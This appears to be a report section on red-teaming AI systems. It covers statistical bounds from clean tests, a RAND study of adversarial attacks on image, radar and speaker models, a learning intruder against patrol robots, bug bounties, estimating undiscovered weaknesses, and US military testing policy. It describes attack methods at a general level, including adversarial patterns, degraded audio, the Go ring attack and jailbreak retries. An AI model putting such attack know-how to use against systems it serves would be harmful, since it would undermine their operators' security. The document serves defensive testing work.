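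## Red-teaming a system before and during service

Operators use red teams to find a system's weaknesses before adversaries do. If the red team finds an exploit, the operator knows what to repair. If it finds nothing, the operator has to work out whether the system is hard to beat or the test was too easy.

### What a clean test proves

If testers make *n* attempts to beat a system and all of them fail, the limit of three divided by the exposure applies again, with attempts as the exposure. Suppose the attempts are independent and each has the same chance *p* of succeeding. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which all *n* would fail only 5% of the time:

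$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

A program that plays 300 test games without a loss could still lose 1% of its games. OpenAI Five Arena had 7,257 games, so a 1% loss rate would have meant about 73 losses. The bots lost 42, or 0.58%. At that rate, they would get through 300 games without a loss about 18% of the time, so a test of that size could have failed to show that they were beatable.

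The upper bound on a system's failure rate shrinks slowly as the test grows. It takes about 30,000 attempts without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, and a service with a million attempts a day could still fail 100 times a day at that rate. Repeating the same attempt adds little evidence. If ten testers each play 30 nearly identical games, the test provides evidence closer to that of ten independent attempts than 300, and the bound after ten attempts without a failure is 26%.

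The bound also doesn't cover people who attack differently from the testers. Suppose the 300 clean games came from ordinary players, but after release 5% of games come from people who know a trick that works 80% of the time. The program would then lose 4% of all its games to those people alone, which is four times the bound, or about 290 losses in an event the size of Arena. KataGo had a good record against ordinary users for years, but that record was almost no help in predicting how the program would do against rings of stones.

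Outsiders may be more skilled than the testers, or more varied. A thousand volunteers will try things that never occur to five colleagues with the same training. Outsiders may also be better informed. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, measured how much an attacker's information matters in a simple case. The researchers trained a neural network to sort small photographs into ten categories, which it did correctly 73% of the time. They then altered the photographs to fool it, varying how much information the attacker had.

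| What the attacker knows | Accuracy left after the attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the network's parameters | 8% |
| Training data and design | 10% |
| Design only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

An attacker who knew nothing about the network could build a substitute, use it to design the attack and still do most of the damage. Testers without inside knowledge would therefore have slightly underestimated the worst attack. Zhang and colleagues warn that results will vary between systems and recommend that the US military repeat the measurement on the models it uses.

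### Matching the test to the threat

An operator needs to decide which adversary a test should represent before designing it. Zhang and colleagues suggest asking whether an adversary wants to interfere with the system at all, what it could plausibly do, and what resources the attack and a defence would each require. The answers determine how much effort the red team needs to make and what it should be given to work with.

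Suppose outsiders need 1,000 hours on average to find an exploit, at a constant hazard rate. Equally skilled red-teamers who spend 100 hours have only about a 10% chance of finding one first. For a 95% chance, they need about 3,000 hours. Few operators can match the effort of a large crowd, so they have to compensate with more skilled testers, automated search or better access to the system.

Testers should usually have more access than adversaries will have at first, because secrets leak and people can reverse-engineer a captured device. For a model that anyone can download, testers need white-box access just to match the public. The operator should record which exploits depended on inside knowledge, since an outsider would probably take longer to find those.

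The red team should also face the same time limit and consequences of failure as real attackers. Someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot can often fail a hundred times and carry on, while a burglar who trips an alarm has probably lost the chance. A red team would therefore exaggerate the threat from burglars if it could retry freely, and understate the threat to the chatbot if each member had only one attempt.

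Adversaries share what they find, so testers should start by trying every published exploit. One expert at the UK AI Security Institute broke a system in ten minutes using a weakness that was already public. Testers should also pool their results partway through, as players did on Reddit during Arena, though having two teams work separately first is useful.

The Go experiments support using both people and programs. Automated search found the ring attack after people had missed it for years. Pelrine then adapted it to Leela Zero much better than the program did. A red team can use a program to look for strange failures, ask people to work out the general idea behind each one, and then have the program search for variations.

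### A learning intruder against patrol robots

Ward, Bott and colleagues (2025), for example, matched a test to a particular threat in *Time-Constrained Intelligent Adversaries for Automation Vulnerability Testing*. They imagined an insider who wants to plant a listening device in a building that robots patrol. The insider can watch the robots for a limited time and gets one attempt. The attempt succeeds if no robot visits the chosen spot for 30, 90 or 180 seconds.

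The intruder was a small neural network that began each trial with no information about the building or the robots' patrol method. Its inputs were how long ago a robot had visited each spot, how close the robots were and how fast they were approaching. It could learn without attacking by checking, for example, whether an attack started 90 seconds earlier would have worked. It observed for at least half the available time. Once it estimated less than a 99.9% chance of getting an opportunity before time ran out, it attacked the next time it predicted success.

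Ward and colleagues simulated four patrol methods on three maps, with teams of 1 to 12 robots, and recorded 50 hours of patrols for each combination. They then tested the new intruder and four others on the recordings. The table gives average success rates.

| Intruder | 5 minutes available | 20 minutes | 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks a random spot at a random time | 53% | 53% | 52% |
| Attacks the first spot a robot leaves | 37% | 37% | 38% |
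| Earlier learning program | 47% | 51% | 56% |
| New learning program | 60% | 71% | 76% |
| Knows in advance what the robots will do | 94% | 96% | 97% |

Random attacks already worked more than half the time, so the benefit of watching is how much more often the new program succeeded than the random intruder. The difference was 7 percentage points with five minutes available, 18 with 20 minutes and 24 with an hour. A five-minute test would have missed most of what the intruder could learn in an hour.

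In initial trials, the network improved little beyond an hour, but Ward and colleagues had designed it to learn quickly from little data, and they think a larger one might do better with more time. The last row of the table shows how much room for improvement there was. It describes an intruder who can foresee random choices, which is impossible, but it shows that openings almost always existed.

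Adding robots to the patrol reduced intrusions, but less so when the intruder first learned by watching. Going from one robot to 12 cut the random intruder's success rate from 82% to 25%, and the learner's from 91% to 44%. A team that tested the 12-robot patrol with random attacks would have concluded that it stopped 75% of intruders, when it stopped only 56% of those who watched first.

In one patrol method, each robot chose its next stop at random. The learner beat this method 74% of the time, more often than it beat any other. The robots were hard to predict but left large areas unvisited for long periods, and the random intruder also did best against them. In the safest method overall, robots bid for stops in a kind of auction, and the learner succeeded 64% of the time.

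Ward and colleagues repeated the test with three real robots patrolling an office at random, using 25 recordings of 20 minutes each. As the time an intruder needed rose from 30 to 180 seconds, the learner succeeded in 92%, 84% and 68% of trials, while random attacks succeeded in 80%, 72% and 56%. The learner's lead was only three of the 25 trials each time. When the intruder needed 30 seconds, the crude rule of attacking the first spot a robot left beat the learner by succeeding in every trial.

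Nobody physically attacked anything in these trials. The intruder could always see every robot's position, which a real one could seldom do unnoticed. The program also treated a failed attack as no worse than never attacking, so a real insider would probably be more cautious. Ward and colleagues present the method as a cheap way to find weaknesses in the automated part of a security system. It doesn't replace a full red-team exercise, which might also include tricking the guards.

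### Cheap attacks before clever ones

A red team can waste its budget on attacks that look impressive in research papers but no adversary would bother with. Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects from AI pose less risk to US military systems than academic research implies. These attacks require a lot of knowledge about the target and are hard to carry out in the field. Simpler methods are often cheaper and more effective.

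In one experiment, researchers with full knowledge of three image-recognition models designed colourful printed patterns to stop them from detecting a Jeep. Adding the patterns to images digitally cut detection to nearly zero. When the researchers attached printed copies to the Jeep and filmed it from a drone, the patterns interfered with detection at about 30 metres but stopped working higher up, where the camera couldn't make them out. An army might need a pattern the size of a football field to hide something from a distant reconnaissance aircraft.

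They add that even if a pattern fooled the model in 99% of video frames, the model would still identify the vehicle every 3.3 seconds on average. But neighbouring frames look almost the same, so the few correct identifications could come in a short burst, followed by a long gap.

Simple methods did better on sound. Zhang and colleagues used a program that identified speakers of Mandarin Chinese correctly 82% of the time. A well-known AI-designed attack, which adds static too faint to hear, cut this to 70%. Ordinary static cut it to 56%, and lowering the recording's sampling rate cut it to 32%. Making the recording quieter was the only simple method that did less than the AI-designed attack, leaving accuracy at 75%.

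Comparing the AI attack with lowering the audio's sampling rate is somewhat unfair, because researchers designed the attack to fool programs that transcribe speech, which it does extremely well. But the attack was unreliable when played over the air, whereas anyone can lower a sampling rate. A 10% reduction noticeably hurt accuracy, and people couldn't hear the difference. Lowering the sampling rate therefore counts as an exploit, even though finding it took no AI expertise.

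A test plan should begin with what an adversary could do easily, such as adding noise or covering the target, under field conditions. The team can use its remaining resources on specially designed attacks, mainly where the easy ones fail. It should also test the whole system together. Zhang and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of sensor, since a printed pattern won't fool a radar, but they also describe the 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Two of the car's three sensor systems had failed to identify her correctly, so a simple majority vote would have failed too.

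The RAND finding covers only hiding. The study left out decoys, which waste the defender's time by making a system detect targets that aren't there, so the finding doesn't justify leaving them out of a test plan. Attacks may also take less effort now, because AI models can do much of the work of designing them. Newer attacks on speaker recognition in the study already needed no inside knowledge and worked over the air, though mostly in quiet rooms with the microphone beside the speaker.

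### Testing after release

Every repair needs a new test, and the attackers in it should know what changed. An easier test proves little, as an example from Zhang and colleagues shows. They trained a model to find vehicles in radar images, and it scored 57% on a standard measure of accuracy. Simulated metal reflectors placed on the vehicles cut the score to 32%. After they retrained the model on images with reflectors, it scored 56%. They concluded that the tactic no longer worked, but they had not tested the model against attackers who knew about the retraining.

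But the retrained model faced a reflector in the same central position as before. An adversary who knew about the retraining would try other positions, several reflectors at once or larger ones, which might hide the vehicle completely. KataGo's May 2023 network also beat the attack it had trained against, then lost many games once the attackers adapted. In a proper retest, the red team gets the repaired system, a description of the repair and enough time to look for a way around it.

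Operators can get more attempts by offering a *bounty*, a reward for anyone who reports an exploit. If the bounty pays for any failure, people will send in one-off failures. Anthropic's bounty avoided this by asking for a universal jailbreak. The reward also has to compete with what an exploit is worth elsewhere, or the people with the best ones won't report them.

A bounty that nobody wins is hard to interpret unless the operator knows how hard people tried. The operator should log attempts and ask all participants, including those who found nothing, how many hours they spent. Many bounties pay only the first person to report a weakness, which saves money but discourages others from reporting that they found it too. If operators also paid a small amount for independent duplicate reports, they could see which weaknesses are easy to find.

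Bounties miss most criminals, who are unwilling to talk to the operator, so the operator also has to monitor the system in use. Users often notice problems early, but their reports help only if they are taken seriously. RAF crews reported fighters shooting from below, and their debriefing officers dismissed the reports. Public forums can also reveal attacks. Go players, for example, discussed the ring attack openly while they were learning it.

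A rise in the failure rate can reveal an exploit that nobody reports. Suppose a system handles 1,000 games a day and normally loses six of them. An alarm set to go off at 14 or more losses in a day would go off by chance on about one day in 280. If an exploit doubled the losses to 12 a day, the alarm would take about three days to go off on average.

Counting failures per user can be faster. If a team had the average 0.58% human chance of winning each Arena game, it would win three in a row about once in five million attempts. Strong teams have better odds, but the team that won ten in a row would have stood out well before its tenth win. None of this works if the operator can't recognise a failure. Zhang and colleagues expect software updates to take hours once a fix exists, but say the time to detect an attack varies widely because it depends on luck, spot checks and statistical alerts.

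### Estimating what nobody has found

Two teams that work separately can also give an estimate of how many weaknesses neither has found. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. They catch some, mark them, put them back and see what share of the next catch has marks. If one red team finds *A* weaknesses, another finds *B*, and *m* are on both lists, the estimated total is:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{A \times B}{m}$$

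Suppose one team finds 20 weaknesses and a second finds 15, with 10 in common. The second team found half of the first team's list, so its 15 are presumably about half of all the weaknesses, which makes the total about 30. Together the teams found 25 different weaknesses, so about five remain undiscovered.

Estimating the total number of weaknesses from the overlap between two teams' findings assumes that every weakness is equally easy to find, which is rarely true. Suppose a system has 100 weaknesses. Twenty are easy, and each team has a 90% chance of finding any one of them. The other 80 are hard, with a 5% chance each. On average each team finds 22, and about 16 of these are the same. Multiplying the two teams' counts and dividing by the overlap gives an estimated total of about 30, which implies that the teams have missed only about two weaknesses when they have actually missed about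 72.

If teams read the same papers or compare notes, their lists will overlap more than lists from independent searches would, and the estimate of the total number of weaknesses will be too low. Very different methods can make the estimate too high, because people may find one kind of weakness and a program another, leaving little overlap. The operator can learn more by comparing two teams of people, or two automated searches, than by comparing one of each.

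The estimate is unstable when the teams find few of the same weaknesses. If each team finds ten, the estimated total is 33 when three overlap and 100 when only one does. With no overlap, the formula gives no answer. The teams also have to agree on what counts as the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues' nine ring attacks on KataGo, for example, could count as one weakness or nine. Testers therefore have good reason to continue when the estimate is large, but little reason to stop just because it is small.

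### What US military policy requires

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires testing to give "sufficient confidence" that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons work as expected in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". It covers weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves and those that attack only targets a person has selected.

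The Department of Defense required more in the 2012 version of the directive, which said that testing would "ensure" this. Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, a policy institute, calls the new wording softer. It is also more realistic, since no finite test can ensure that a weapon will withstand every countermeasure. The 2023 directive still uses the word "ensure" in its more detailed section on testing.

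After the weapon enters service, the military must collect data on it, test any further changes to make sure they haven't weakened critical safety features, and watch for changes in the weapon or its surroundings that call for more testing. Tests of AI systems must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram them with new data. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. If expected enemy countermeasures later change so much that the old approval no longer covers them, the weapon needs a new review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need.

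The directive requires only a standard that suits the possible consequences. It doesn't specify how many attempts a test needs, how skilled the opposing team should be or what failure rate is acceptable. It also excludes unarmed systems, so it wouldn't cover AI systems that only search reconnaissance images, like the ones in the RAND study. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to specific weapons, so outsiders can't judge how demanding the tests are.

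On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days. That deadline passed in early September, so a newer text may have replaced the 2023 one. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the order also requires an annual review, which gives the directive a fixed revision cycle for the first time. This could help the rules keep up with new countermeasures.

The same order directs the military to adopt AI faster. In a letter to the defense secretary that month, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the department would limit the risks if the revision shortened testing. By the rule of three (3/*n*), cutting a test that finds no failures from 3,000 attempts to 1,000 raises the failure rate it can't rule out from 0.1% to 0.3%, even if the enemy attacks exactly as the testers did.
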